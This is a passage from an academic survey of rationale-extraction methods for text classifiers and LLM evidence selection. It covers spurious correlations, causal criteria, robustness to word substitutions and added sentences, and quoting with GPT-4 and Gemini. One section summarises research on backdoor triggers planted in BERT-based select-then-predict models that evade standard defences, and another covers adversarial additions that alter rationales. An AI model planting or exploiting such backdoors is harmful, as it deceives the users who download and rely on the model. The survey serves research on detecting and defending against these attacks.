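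If a reader knows only that the taste comment is favourable, the brand is reputable with probability 0.9, so the smell comment is favourable with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The smell rating is then positive with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. The taste comment has no effect on the smell rating in this model, yet it predicts the rating correctly about three times out of four.

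The smell comment is still the better predictor here, with 0.53 bits of information about the rating compared with 0.20 for taste. A selector that found the best sentence would choose smell, although training might get stuck on taste first. Chang and colleagues built a harder case in which the smell sentence influences the rating, the rating influences the reviewer's overall verdict, and the palate sentence depends on the other two. They chose the probabilities so that each sentence predicts the rating correctly 90% of the time, which means that even a perfectly trained MMI selector would not favor the smell sentence.

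### Invariant rationalization

Their solution, invariant rationalization, uses training data from several environments, which are groups of data with different spurious correlations but the same true relation. In their example, the second environment differs from the first only in that 60% of smell sentences are favourable instead of 50%. The table shows how often each sentence predicts the rating correctly.

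| Sentence | Favourable, environment 1 | Favourable, environment 2 | Unfavourable, environment 1 | Unfavourable, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Overall | 90.0% | 92.6% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Palate | 90.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Only the smell sentence has the same meaning in both environments. Chang and colleagues turn this into a condition on the rationale:

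maximise I(Y; Z), subject to Y ⊥ E | Z.

E is the environment. The condition means that once the rationale is known, the environment gives no further information about the label, or equivalently, H(Y|Z, E) = H(Y|Z).

To enforce the condition, they train two predictors on the same rationales. One, fᵢ, sees only the rationale, while the other, fₑ, is also told which environment the text came from. With Lᵢ and Lₑ for their cross-entropies and g for the selector, training solves

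min over g and fᵢ, max over fₑ: Lᵢ + λ h(Lᵢ − Lₑ),

where h can be max(0, t). If both predictors are well trained, knowing the environment never hurts, so Lₑ is at most Lᵢ. When it helps, the selector pays a penalty and has to look for other text.

The penalty can be very small. In the example above, if the two environments are equally common, knowing the environment improves predictions from the overall sentence by only about 0.002 bits, against a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits. Exact probabilities would be enough to detect the problem with the sentence, but a network trained on a limited number of reviews could easily miss this difference. The method therefore needs environments that differ substantially.

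Chang and colleagues also prove that selecting the smell sentence gives the lowest loss in the worst possible test environment. They assume enough data, a sufficiently flexible predictor and perfect training.

### Planted punctuation and correlated beers

In their first experiment, they planted a spurious clue by adding commas and full stops to IMDB film reviews. The choice of mark agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other. In the test data it agreed only 10% and 30% of the time, so a model relying on the marks would usually be wrong there.

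The 2016 design selected the planted marks in 78.2% of test reviews and classified 72.3% of reviews correctly. Invariant rationalization never selected the marks and classified 87.1% correctly. A predictor that used only the marks would have classified about 20% correctly, so the 2016 model must also have used real evidence.

Chang and colleagues left out the method that penalizes evidence outside the rationale because it was bound to fail. Any mark that its selector dropped would have helped the second predictor guess the label, and the selector would have been penalized for dropping it. A remedy for degeneration can thus make a spurious correlation harder to avoid.

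The second experiment used beer reviews with naturally correlated ratings. Chang and colleagues reversed Lei and colleagues' filtering. They trained on the half of the reviews whose rating a linear regression predicted best from the ratings of the other aspects, excluding the overall score. The best-predicted quarter of all reviews formed one environment and the next quarter formed the other, with 5,000 training reviews from each. The table gives the F1 overlap with human annotations when the selector kept one block of 20 words.

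| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 12.3 | 34.3 | 21.6 |
| With leftover predictor | 14.5 | 35.8 | 22.6 |
| Invariant rationalization | 53.5 | 42.6 | 48.0 |

Invariant rationalization had the highest F1 in eight of nine comparisons, using blocks of 10, 20 and 30 words. Crowd workers who saw only the rationale also guessed its aspect most accurately when invariant rationalization had selected it. Classification accuracy would not have revealed the difference. For appearance, the model with the leftover predictor classified 82.6% of validation reviews correctly and the invariant model 81.3%, even though the former had mostly selected the wrong sentences.

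### Where the environments come from

Someone has to divide the data into environments, and the beer experiment used ratings of the aspects that the selector was supposed to ignore. Chang and colleagues suggest that dividing by brand would be more natural, since some brands are better on appearance and others on palate. But this would expose only the correlations that vary between brands. If praise for taste predicted the smell rating equally well for every brand, dividing by brand would not expose that correlation.

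The regression also conflicts slightly with the theory, which allows the environment to affect the label only through the text. The regression error depends on the rating that the model has to predict. Reviews whose smell rating agrees with their other ratings go into one environment, and reviews with more disagreement go into the other. Even the smell sentence may therefore relate to the rating somewhat differently in the two environments.

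*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* objects that dividing the data requires prior knowledge of the spurious features and addresses only those already identified. According to a 2022 analysis by Yong Lin and colleagues, which the paper cites, finding a division that eliminates every non-causal feature is nearly impossible. The paper also reports that these methods tend to overfit and are hard to use with large models.

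### Requiring that the leftover text add nothing

The paper's own criterion needs no environments. It starts from a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the brand example, taste is connected to the smell rating by the path

taste comment ← brand → smell comment → smell rating.

Knowing the smell comment blocks this path, because neither the brand nor the taste comment then adds information about the rating. Knowing the middle variable blocks a path where the arrows form a chain (→ o →) or a fork (← o →). Where two arrows meet (→ o ←), the path is blocked unless that variable or one of its effects is known. A set of known variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them.

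The paper proves that if the label has no causal effect on the text, a rationale contains all the label's direct causes exactly when it d-separates the label from the leftover text. The whole text also passes this test, so the usual length penalty is still necessary. In terms of probabilities, the leftover text adds nothing when P(Y|Z) = P(Y|X), which leads to the criterion

minimise KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|Z)).

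One predictor estimates both distributions. It learns with cross-entropy from full texts and rationales. The selector learns only from the divergence and the penalties on length and continuity.

With exact probabilities, this criterion is the same as MMI, although the paper presents it as an alternative. The average divergence equals H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X), and H(Y|X) depends only on the data, so minimizing the divergence means minimizing H(Y|Z), as MMI does. Any advantage must come from how the networks learn. The predictor is also trained on full texts, so it depends less on the selector's current choices, and the selector is trained to match a full set of probabilities instead of a single label.

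The results with pretrained networks fit this explanation. On appearance reviews that Lei and colleagues had already filtered to weaken the correlations, the method had an F1 of 87.1 with BERT, against 29.8 for FR and 14.7 for the 2016 design. With small recurrent networks on the same data, FR scored slightly higher than the method, 82.8 to 80.1. The largest gain came where spurious correlations were weaker but training was difficult. The paper also reports that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to the training settings.

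The method also performed well when the selector was first trained to signal the label through the first token. After the strongest pretraining, its F1 for palate was 63.1, compared with 51.0 for FR.

### Treating spurious text as noise

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, looked at what remains after the selector has removed the rationale. Removing the taste comment from a review does not change what the rest implies about the smell rating, as long as the smell comment is still there. Removing a remark about the bottle's colour doesn't change it either. Only removing the smell comment does. Their criterion is

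maximise KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|X₋Z)),

where X₋Z is the text without the rationale. For the brand example, the criteria give the following values in bits, calculated from exact probabilities.

| Selected text | MMI (higher is better) | D-separation (lower is better) | Change after removal (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell comment | 0.53 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Taste comment | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Colour of the bottle | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

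The d-separation column is 0.53 minus the MMI column, so taste ranks above the bottle in both. The new criterion gives taste and the bottle the same value, zero. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes training easier, because training no longer pushes a selector that starts on irrelevant words towards taste. A penalty added to MMI could have the same effect only if its weight were exactly right. If the weight is too small, taste still scores better than noise, and if it is too large, noise scores as well as the real evidence.

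The criterion is a version of comprehensiveness, and it has the opposite weakness to MMI when evidence is repeated. If two sentences praise the smell equally clearly, removing one barely changes the prediction. The selector gets a large reward only if it selects both, which a tight length limit may prevent.

The table below gives F1 on the original, correlated beer reviews when the selector kept about 10% of the words. "Copied" means the figures come from an earlier paper.

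| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design (copied in the d-separation paper) | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| 2016 design (run by Liu and colleagues) | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| Invariant rationalization (copied) | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| D-separation | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| Spurious text as noise | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

The paper's largest gain was 10.4 points over d-separation, on palate. On hotel reviews, the gains were mostly between 1 and 5 points, and for cleanliness at 10%, a method that adds noise to the rationale did slightly better.

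Between the two rows for the 2016 design, the appearance score rises from 23.6 to 60.0, apparently because of a different implementation. This difference is far larger than the one between the two newest criteria. The newer run also beats the copied scores for invariant rationalization in all nine combinations of aspect and length. Environments may still be useful, since nobody reran the invariant method under the same conditions. But much of the improvement that the d-separation paper reported over the 2016 design disappears against a better-trained baseline.

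The method also has a drawback, because its predictor learns from full texts and leftover texts but never from rationales. Liu and colleagues report the selector's overlap with human marks but no prediction accuracy. To use the selector in a select-then-predict model, someone would have to train another predictor on its output, as FRESH does.

### Choosing the text that the network responds to

Liu and colleagues also dropped MMI in *Breaking Free from MMI*, but their reason was its diminishing returns once a selector has found most of the evidence. Their alternative measures how strongly the predictor responds to a rationale, regardless of what it predicts.

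The method relies on a property of trained networks that other researchers had used to detect unfamiliar inputs. A network's weight matrices usually respond to only some directions in the space of possible inputs. Take an invented layer that triples the first of two input numbers and multiplies the second by zero. The input (1, 0) produces a vector of length 3, and (0, 1) produces a vector of length 0. Text with features that the network has learned should likewise produce a long vector, and unfamiliar text a short one. The two parts therefore have different losses:

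selector: minimise −log ‖Enc(Z)‖,

predictor: minimise the cross-entropy of its prediction from Z.

Enc(Z) is the predictor's final internal vector for the rationale Z, and ‖Enc(Z)‖ is that vector's length, or norm. In a trained predictor, the norm grew faster as the rationale included more of the marked words.

With about 15% of the words selected, F1 rose from 66.5 to 72.7 for appearance and from 65.8 to 68.7 for smell. On hotel reviews, it rose from 46.8 to 48.6 for service and from 35.6 to 39.8 for cleanliness. Adding the norm to the MMI loss raised F1 further, to 75.2 for appearance and 71.3 for smell. Cross-entropy gives the selector useful guidance early in training, and the norm does so later.

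This criterion does not distinguish causes from correlations. If a predictor has learned to infer smell ratings from comments on taste, it will respond strongly to those comments, and the selector will keep them. The selector's loss does not include the label, so the selector depends entirely on what the predictor has learned.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

Other methods ask how the label would change if someone altered the text. *Interventional Rationalization* (Yue and colleagues, 2023) uses backdoor adjustment, a standard formula from causal inference:

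P(Y | do(Z)) = Σ P(Y | Z, u) P(u), summed over the values u of the common cause.

Here do(Z) means setting Z by intervention instead of observing it. In the brand example, the smell rating is positive with probability 0.82 for reputable brands and 0.18 for others, whatever the taste comment says. Observing a favourable taste comment makes a reputable brand more likely, which raises the probability of a positive smell rating to 0.756. Writing a favourable taste comment into a random review leaves the brands evenly split, so the probability is 0.5. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* notes that the probability under intervention is hard to calculate because the data seldom record the common cause. On the correlated beer reviews, with about 10% of the text selected, the paper's method had F1 scores of 54.6 for appearance, 51.1 for smell and 40.2 for palate.

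A 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues estimates how sufficient and how necessary each token is for the label. Liu and colleagues consider it practical only for very short texts, because it assesses every token separately. With BERT, its F1 was 39.0 for appearance and 49.1 for smell, compared with 36.7 and 33.2 for invariant rationalization and 54.6 and 55.1 for Liu and colleagues' noise criterion.

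Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training data instead. A program rewrites the current rationale to fit the opposite label and leaves the rest of the review alone. If a review praises both smell and taste, the rewritten copy criticizes the smell but still praises the taste, so taste no longer predicts the smell label across the pair. This works only if the rationale was already roughly right. If the selector had chosen the taste comment, the program would rewrite that comment and strengthen the false link between taste and the smell label.

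### When cross-entropy misjudges a good rationale

Interlocking can also keep a selector on the wrong text, because the predictor misjudges text that it has rarely seen. Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, a 2025 study, split the training loss into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y|Z) + KL(P(Y|Z) ‖ predictor's estimate).

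The first part, H(Y|Z), depends only on the data, and the second measures how badly the predictor fits this kind of rationale. In the brand example, H(Y|Z) is 0.47 bits for the smell comment and 0.80 for the taste comment. If a predictor trained mostly on taste comments has a misfit of 0.02 bits on taste and 0.40 on smell, the losses are 0.82 for taste and 0.87 for smell, so the selector keeps the taste comment even though it is less informative.

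Liu and colleagues found signs of this in the 2016 design. After about 100 passes through the training data, its selections changed by only around two tokens per review from one update to the next, so the predictor was learning from a narrow range of rationales. On hotel reviews, the trained predictor was sometimes less accurate with the words people had marked than with the model's own selections. They attribute this gap to misfit, although a selector that encoded the label in its choices would produce the same result.

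Training the predictor on random selections should remove the bias, and REAL-X had done this successfully with images. The same method failed completely on beer reviews, because more than 80% of the words in a typical review are irrelevant to the appearance rating. As a compromise, the study replaced about 30% of the selected words with unselected ones from the same review during training, so that the predictor also learned from rationales close to the current one. F1 rose from 66.5 to 72.0 for appearance, from 65.8 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.2 to 59.9 for palate.

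These gains are about as large as those from the norm criterion in the same setup, and by the study's own account, its method addresses only correlation. A higher F1 is therefore weak evidence that a method has separated causes from correlations, since better training can also raise F1.

### What "causal" means here

In Chang and colleagues' example with three equally good sentences, swapping the smell sentence and the overall verdict would not change any probability in the first environment. No criterion calculated from that environment alone can therefore distinguish the sentence that influenced the rating from the one that followed from it. To separate them, a method needs either a second environment or an assumption about the direction of causation.

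*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* makes such an assumption when it rules out any effect of the label on the text. It argues that this usually holds because the text comes first, but acknowledges exceptions. The planted punctuation is an exception because the label determined the marks. These marks carry information about the label beyond what the review contains, so both the d-separation criterion and the noise criterion would reward a selector for keeping them.

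If the assumption holds, the direct causes together are at least as informative as any other part of the text. If the length limit leaves room for all of them, a perfectly trained MMI selector would also find a rationale as informative as the full text. The case for the newer criteria then depends on easier training, or on what happens when the limit is too short to fit all the direct causes.

Even the arrow from the smell comment to the smell rating is questionable. The d-separation paper describes annotators who read the comments and then assign the ratings. On BeerAdvocate, the reviewer writes the text and gives the stars, so both reflect the reviewer's impression of the beer. A brief remark such as "decent nose" conveys only part of that impression, so enthusiasm elsewhere in the review could help predict the smell rating even when the remark is known. In that case, the smell comment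 would not d-separate the rest of the text from the rating, which the theory requires it to do.

The experiments on beer reviews do not test any of these assumptions directly. They use overlap with human annotations to measure causality, but the annotators recorded which aspect each sentence discusses, not what led the reviewer to choose the rating.

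## What happens to rationales when the input changes

Overlap with human annotations describes a selector's choices on a fixed set of texts, so it doesn't show whether the selector would choose the same words after a slight change in phrasing. Zheng and colleagues, who argue that a rationale explains little unless people understand the selector, tested this by replacing single words in film-review sentences from SST.

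### Replacing one word at a time

They trained two models to sort the sentences into five classes: HardKuma, which they call the continuous-relaxation model, and the 2016 design with its score-function gradient, which they call the policy-gradient model. HardKuma classified 47.3% of the test sentences correctly and kept 24.9% of the words. The 2016 design classified 43.3% correctly and kept 23.1% of the words.

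Each altered sentence differed from the original in one noun, verb or adjective. The program hid the word and used BERT to generate 30 candidates to fill the gap. It then chose the highest-ranked candidate that was also listed as a synonym of the original word in WordNet, a lexical database. For example, a "piece" of action moviemaking became a "slice". If none of the candidates was a listed synonym, the program left the original word unchanged.

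Five graduate students checked 20 substitutions each. They judged the sentiment unchanged in 91 of the 100, and Zheng and colleagues report that the old rationale was still adequate in all 91. The finding about rationales is less certain, because in the paper's sample question, students assess the rationale only if they think the prediction should change.

The analysis covers only substitutions that left the model's prediction unchanged. The table shows how many words per sentence entered or left the rationale.

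| Words whose selection changed | HardKuma | 2016 design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 77.4% |
| One | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Two | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Three or more | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for HardKuma and 22.6% for the 2016 design. Usually only one word changed, but the average rationale was about four words long.

In the 2016 design, 78.3% of the changes were at the replaced word itself, which is not very surprising, since the selector was evaluating a different word. In HardKuma, only 29.6% were at the replaced word, and the rest affected other words, often five or more words away. The changes were also spread over many sentences rather than concentrated in a few unstable ones, so a user could not simply learn which sentences to distrust.

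Some of the instability may come from grammatical errors that the program sometimes introduced, such as replacing "has" with "have" or "gives" with "give". These errors account for five of the 14 rationale changes that the paper prints. The comparison between the models is also uncertain, because it uses one trained model of each kind and HardKuma's results can vary greatly with the random seed. HardKuma's count includes words that moved between zero and partial strength, which the 2016 design's binary mask doesn't allow.

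Zheng and colleagues then tested whether people could anticipate the changes. Graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten sentence pairs with the model's actual rationales before and after a substitution. For each of 20 new pairs, they chose between the correct assignment of rationales and a mismatched one. They got 45 of 80 answers right. Guessing would give 40 on average, and 45 or more about 16% of the time. The result is compatible with guessing but also with a modest ability to predict the selector, especially since participants had only ten examples to learn from. Participants didn't have to predict a rationale from scratch, which might be easier than predicting how it changes when a synonym is substituted.

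### When several phrases are each enough

A text can have several adequate rationales, so the rationale can change even when the old one is still adequate. Zheng and colleagues expected it to stay the same in that case. Take the invented sentence "A warm and funny film" and a selector that keeps one word. If the selector scores "warm" at 2.1 and "funny" at 2.0, it keeps "warm". If replacing "film" with "movie" lowers the score of "warm" to 1.9, the selector keeps "funny" instead. The rationale has changed completely, but either word supports a positive label.

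Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a way to find such alternatives for a trained classifier. Their program removes words one at a time, each time picking the one whose removal lowers the classifier's score least. It then restores the words in reverse order until those restored are enough for the original decision. It sets this group aside and searches the remaining words for another. In one beer review, the program found three non-overlapping groups, each enough by itself for a positive smell prediction.

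The number of alternatives can be very large. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) gives a formal example in which one input has many sufficient subsets, all of the smallest possible size. For illustration, suppose a classifier answers "positive" whenever at least five of ten features are present. If all ten are present, any five of them guarantee the answer, which gives 252 equally short explanations.

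Training a selector only for accurate predictions and short rationales does not favor a consistent choice between "warm" and "funny" in the example. The comprehensiveness condition in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* would make switching less likely because it does not allow the selector to leave out strong evidence. The selector would have to keep both words, which a tight length limit can make impossible.

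A changed rationale is therefore not necessarily a bad one, and it does not break the narrow guarantee. It also does not show that the selector was passing on a label, because the prediction stayed the same. But where HardKuma's rationale changed at other words, the replaced word influenced whether the selector kept them. If the replaced word was not in the rationale, the reader could not tell from the rationale that it had affected what the predictor received.

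This also limits how people can use rationales to compare texts. If a model highlights the acting in one review and the plot in another, a reader can't conclude that the plot mattered less in the first. To test whether either selection is enough to support the prediction, a researcher could apply the old mask to the altered sentence and check whether the predictor still gives the same label.

### Adding text that should not matter

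Selection might make predictions more robust, because the selector can drop irrelevant text. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding text that left the correct answer unchanged. Random words or an unrelated Wikipedia sentence lowered scores by only about 1 to 2 points, even for a classifier that read the full text. Sentences that resembled task-relevant text lowered scores much more. One example was "The tea looks horrible", added to a positive review of a beer's appearance.

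The table shows scores before and after adding such a sentence, averaged over placing it at the beginning and at the end. All models used BERT. "Bottleneck" is the model by Paranjape and colleagues. Scores are F1 for SQuAD, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage, and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Full text | Bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
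| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models with a selector are generally more robust on four of the five tasks, because their scores fell less. The advantage is very large on beer reviews, where the full-text classifier fell below the 68.9% it would have got by always giving the more common label. On MultiRC and SQuAD, however, the models with a selector started from lower scores. With the added sentence, all three models scored about the same on MultiRC, and the full-text model was still the best on SQuAD.

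On hotel reviews, selection made the problem worse. To find out why, Chen and colleagues added sentences about a car to the reviews. The bottleneck model's selector kept the adjective 98.5% of the time when the car was "dirty" or "clean", but 50% of the time when it was "old" or "new". The selector had apparently learned to select words about cleanliness, whatever they described. The beer selector kept "horrible" or "fabulous" in a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. A misleading adjective in a short rationale is weighed against fewer other words from the review, which may be why the full-text classifier did better.

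The position of the added sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, the bottleneck model's F1 fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. Chen and colleagues suggest that the selector had learned where evidence usually appears in the training data.

### Training the selector to leave text out

Training with human-marked evidence can make a selector better at finding evidence without making it better at rejecting text that resembles it. On MultiRC, this training raised the bottleneck model's overlap with human evidence from 15.8 to 36.1, but its selector also kept the added sentence 58.7% of the time, up from 35.8%. Training with marks raised accuracy on normal texts, but when the sentence was added, models trained with and without marks performed about equally well on all three tasks that had marks.

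Direct training on what to ignore worked better. Chen and colleagues added random Wikipedia sentences to the training texts and penalized the selector for keeping them. On FEVER, a misleading sentence then lowered the bottleneck model's accuracy only from 87.6% to 87.0%. When that sentence came first, the selector kept the real evidence and dropped the addition in 65% of cases, up from 32%. This is encouraging because the selector was trained on sentences unrelated to the claims but tested on sentences that closely resembled the claims.

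In *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained selectors on the same kind of misleading sentence they used in the test. The table gives results, in percent, for BERT on texts with an added sentence.

| Selector's training | MultiRC: added text kept | Other text kept | Accuracy | FEVER: added text kept | Other text kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
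| Human marks only | 87.5 | 8.2 | 64.4 | 66.7 | 17.8 | 76.7 |
| Drop the added sentence | 1.4 | 98.4 | 66.2 | 0.2 | 96.7 | 87.7 |
| Human marks, with added sentences in training | 9.5 | 14.4 | 69.4 | 0.5 | 24.4 | 87.5 |

The second selector protects the predictor well, but its rationales explain almost nothing because they keep nearly all of the original text. The third produces short rationales and is about as accurate or better, but with RoBERTa it still kept 32.1% of the added text on MultiRC. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same altered texts reached 61.6% on MultiRC and 84.8% on FEVER with BERT, so the selector provided some extra protection. The study does not show how well this protection works against other kinds of misleading text.

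### Changing the rationale but not the prediction

A model's rationale can change even when its prediction does not. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) looked for short additions to the input that would change the rationale without changing the prediction. They tested the 2016 design, the bottleneck model, SPECTRA, FR and DR on five datasets, and found all five vulnerable. The additions were mostly meaningless strings of words and were found using the models' internals, so accidental changes of this kind are probably much rarer.

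For SPECTRA on beer reviews, they compared these additions with the misleading sentences from the 2022 study.

| Added text | Accuracy | Overlap with human marks | Share of added text selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the rationale | 91.7 → 91.1 | 38.6 → 26.9 | 51.1% |
| Aimed at the prediction | 91.1 → 76.9 | 38.3 → 37.0 | 14.9% |

The first kind of addition mainly reduced overlap and the second mainly reduced accuracy, so both measures are needed to detect both problems reliably.

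Much of the newly selected text was not evidence at all, so having several sufficient phrases does not explain these changes well. In 57.0% of the affected beer reviews, the 2016 design tended to choose punctuation or other meaningless tokens, and in 48.1%, DR chose text unrelated to appearance. But the selector often also kept real evidence. In the SPECTRA test, it retained 83% of the human-marked words it had originally selected, which may be why the predictions hardly changed. The new rationales were still faithful in the narrow sense, but they were much less useful to a reader.

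Neither using BERT nor training on human marks prevented the problem, and training for robust predictions didn't reliably help either. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) used altered training texts as part of a method that reduced the success rate of attacks on predictions by up to 69%. When the 2024 study trained the 2016 design on altered texts from that work, the design's rationales were not significantly more stable. On film reviews, the rationales from a version with a small recurrent network became less stable.

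### Triggers planted in the training data

The changes described so far affect a model after training. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training, so that a certain phrase, the trigger, makes the model output a label the attacker chose. *Backdooring Rationalization* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that selection offers some protection against ordinary backdoors, because the selector drops some triggers before they reach the predictor. But on FEVER, two existing methods still produced the attacker's label in 47% to 62% of cases.

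A version of the attack designed for select-then-predict models succeeded in 100% of cases when there was no defence. On normal FEVER texts, the attacked model's accuracy and overlap with human marks were both within one point of a clean model's. Four standard defences reduced the success rate on FEVER, but never below 83%. The attack also reached 100% on MultiRC, but this is less striking because a clean model already gave the attacker's label in 64% to 75% of cases.

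Kong and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training process, such as a developer who publishes a compromised model for others to download. Users could not detect the backdoor by checking the model's accuracy and rationales on normal texts. The select-then-predict design may still help, because a trigger that works through the predictor has to appear in the rationale, where a reader might notice it. A trigger that only changes which other words the selector keeps need not appear there.

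## Selecting evidence with large language models

A large language model can serve as both selector and predictor. One call picks evidence from the input, and another uses that evidence to answer. The selector returns sentences or quotations instead of a mask, and a program copies them into the predictor's prompt. The predictor can read the rest of the text only if the program also includes it in that prompt.

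### Selection-Inference

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, built a system of this kind for logic puzzles. They had found that language models were good at single inferences but struggled with problems that needed several. Their selector reads a list of facts and a question, then picks a few of the facts. The predictor reads only those facts, without the question, and writes one new fact. The program adds the new fact to the list and repeats the process a fixed number of times. The last new fact is the answer. For the facts C_t at step t, a question q, a selector s and a predictor p,

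f_t = p(s(C_t, q)), and C_(t+1) = C_t ∪ {f_t}.

In one of their examples, the question is what colour Greg is. The list contains the facts that Greg and Brian are lions and that Brian is white, along with irrelevant facts about other animals.

| Step | Facts the selector picks | Fact the predictor adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brian is a lion; Brian is white | Lions are often white |
| 2 | Greg is a lion; lions are often white | Greg is white |

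When the selector could write its choices freely, it often made up facts. Creswell and colleagues therefore had the language model score every fact on the list as a possible continuation of the prompt, and the program took the most probable one. The predictor never receives the question, so it cannot answer directly from it.

The experiments used ten sets of artificial puzzles, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and five solved examples in each prompt. They compared the system with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering but can still read the whole problem.

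| Method | 7 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 2.9% | 31.2% |
| Chain of thought | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Selection-Inference | 58.8% | – |

The 2.9% figure exaggerates the benefit, because an answer counted only if it matched the correct wording exactly. When the small model could choose from a list of answers, it got 57.3% right without selection. The comparison with chain of thought is more informative, since both methods had to generate the answer. Training the selector and predictor on worked proofs raised accuracy on one group of puzzles from 57.9% to 79.0%. These models are now far behind the best ones, so the accuracies are mainly of historical interest.

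### Trained modules, a stopping rule and search

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) extended the method to science questions and longer proofs. Its selector outputs only sentence labels, such as "sent 3", and the program inserts the corresponding sentences. This almost eliminates made-up facts. For a question about how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport, the system combines two given sentences to infer that airport runways are pathways for airplanes. It then adds a sentence saying that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and infers that more runways would reduce congestion.

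After each inference, another trained model, the halter, judges whether the question can now be answered. If so, the halter receives the inference and the possible answers, but not the question, and picks the closest match. If the system reaches its step limit without an answer, it returns "Unknown".

Another model scores partial chains of reasoning so the system can search for a good chain. If the system keeps three chains and tries five next steps for each, it scores 15 chains and again keeps the best three. The table gives accuracy in percent. "One pass" means a single model writes the whole proof.

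| Method | Logic puzzles | Five-step puzzles | Science, relevant facts only | Science, with irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and inference, with search | 88.1 | 63.4 | 83.2 | 72.9 |
| Selection and inference, no search | 78.3 | 38.4 | 72.4 | 55.9 |
| Proof in one pass, with halter and search | 85.4 | 56.8 | 82.9 | 76.2 |
| Proof and answer in one pass | 65.4 | 60.4 | 64.6 | 7.8 |

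Much of the accuracy came from the search. On science questions with irrelevant facts, the one-pass method with search was slightly more accurate than the full system, but it made up facts in 40% of problems. With separate selection and inference, at most 1% of problems had made-up facts.

Creswell and Shanahan use "faithful" in a special sense, to describe reasoning that follows the rules of logic. Their design ensures that each step uses only given or previously derived statements, but not that every inference is correct. They trained each module separately on correct proofs and did not train the whole system to produce correct answers. Unlike cooperative training, this method does not reward the selector and predictor for developing a code.

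### Three ways to combine evidence with an answer

Many systems ask a language model for quotations without restricting what it reads. For a document x, a question q, evidence e and an answer y, there are three common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Evidence | Answer | Can unselected text affect the answer if the evidence stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut | e = s(q, x) | y = p(q, e) | No |
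| Quote, then answer | e = s(q, x) | y = p(q, x, e) | Yes |
| Answer, then quote | e = s(q, x, y) | y = p(q, x) | Yes |

A system built on a large language model keeps the narrow guarantee of a select-then-predict model only if the answering step receives the selected text and nothing else from the document. When a model quotes and then answers in one pass, the quotation can influence the answer, but so can the rest of the document, which is still in the prompt. When the model answers first, the quotation cannot have influenced the answer. The two outputs can look identical to a user who doesn't know how the system works.

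### Quoted evidence in GPT-4 and Gemini

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, compared these arrangements using GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 texts from each of five datasets with human-marked evidence. The task in SciFact is to decide whether a research abstract supports a claim, in WikiAttack whether a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack, and in HealthFC whether a medical document supports a health claim. The other two datasets were MultiRC and Evidence Inference.

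GPT-4 and Gemini could usually copy text exactly. On MultiRC, SciFact and WikiAttack, they returned no valid quotations in fewer than 5% of cases. On the long trial reports of Evidence Inference, GPT-4 returned none in 40% of cases and Gemini in 25%.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent. "Marked evidence only" is a hard cut in which people did the selecting.

| Dataset | Answer only | Answer, then quote | Quote, then answer | Marked evidence only | Marked evidence removed |
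|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 | 82.7 | 66.3 |
| SciFact | 84.3 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 90.7 | 63.3 |
| WikiAttack | 77.7 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 91.7 | 53.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 92.0 | 72.1 |
| HealthFC | 73.3 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 67.7 |

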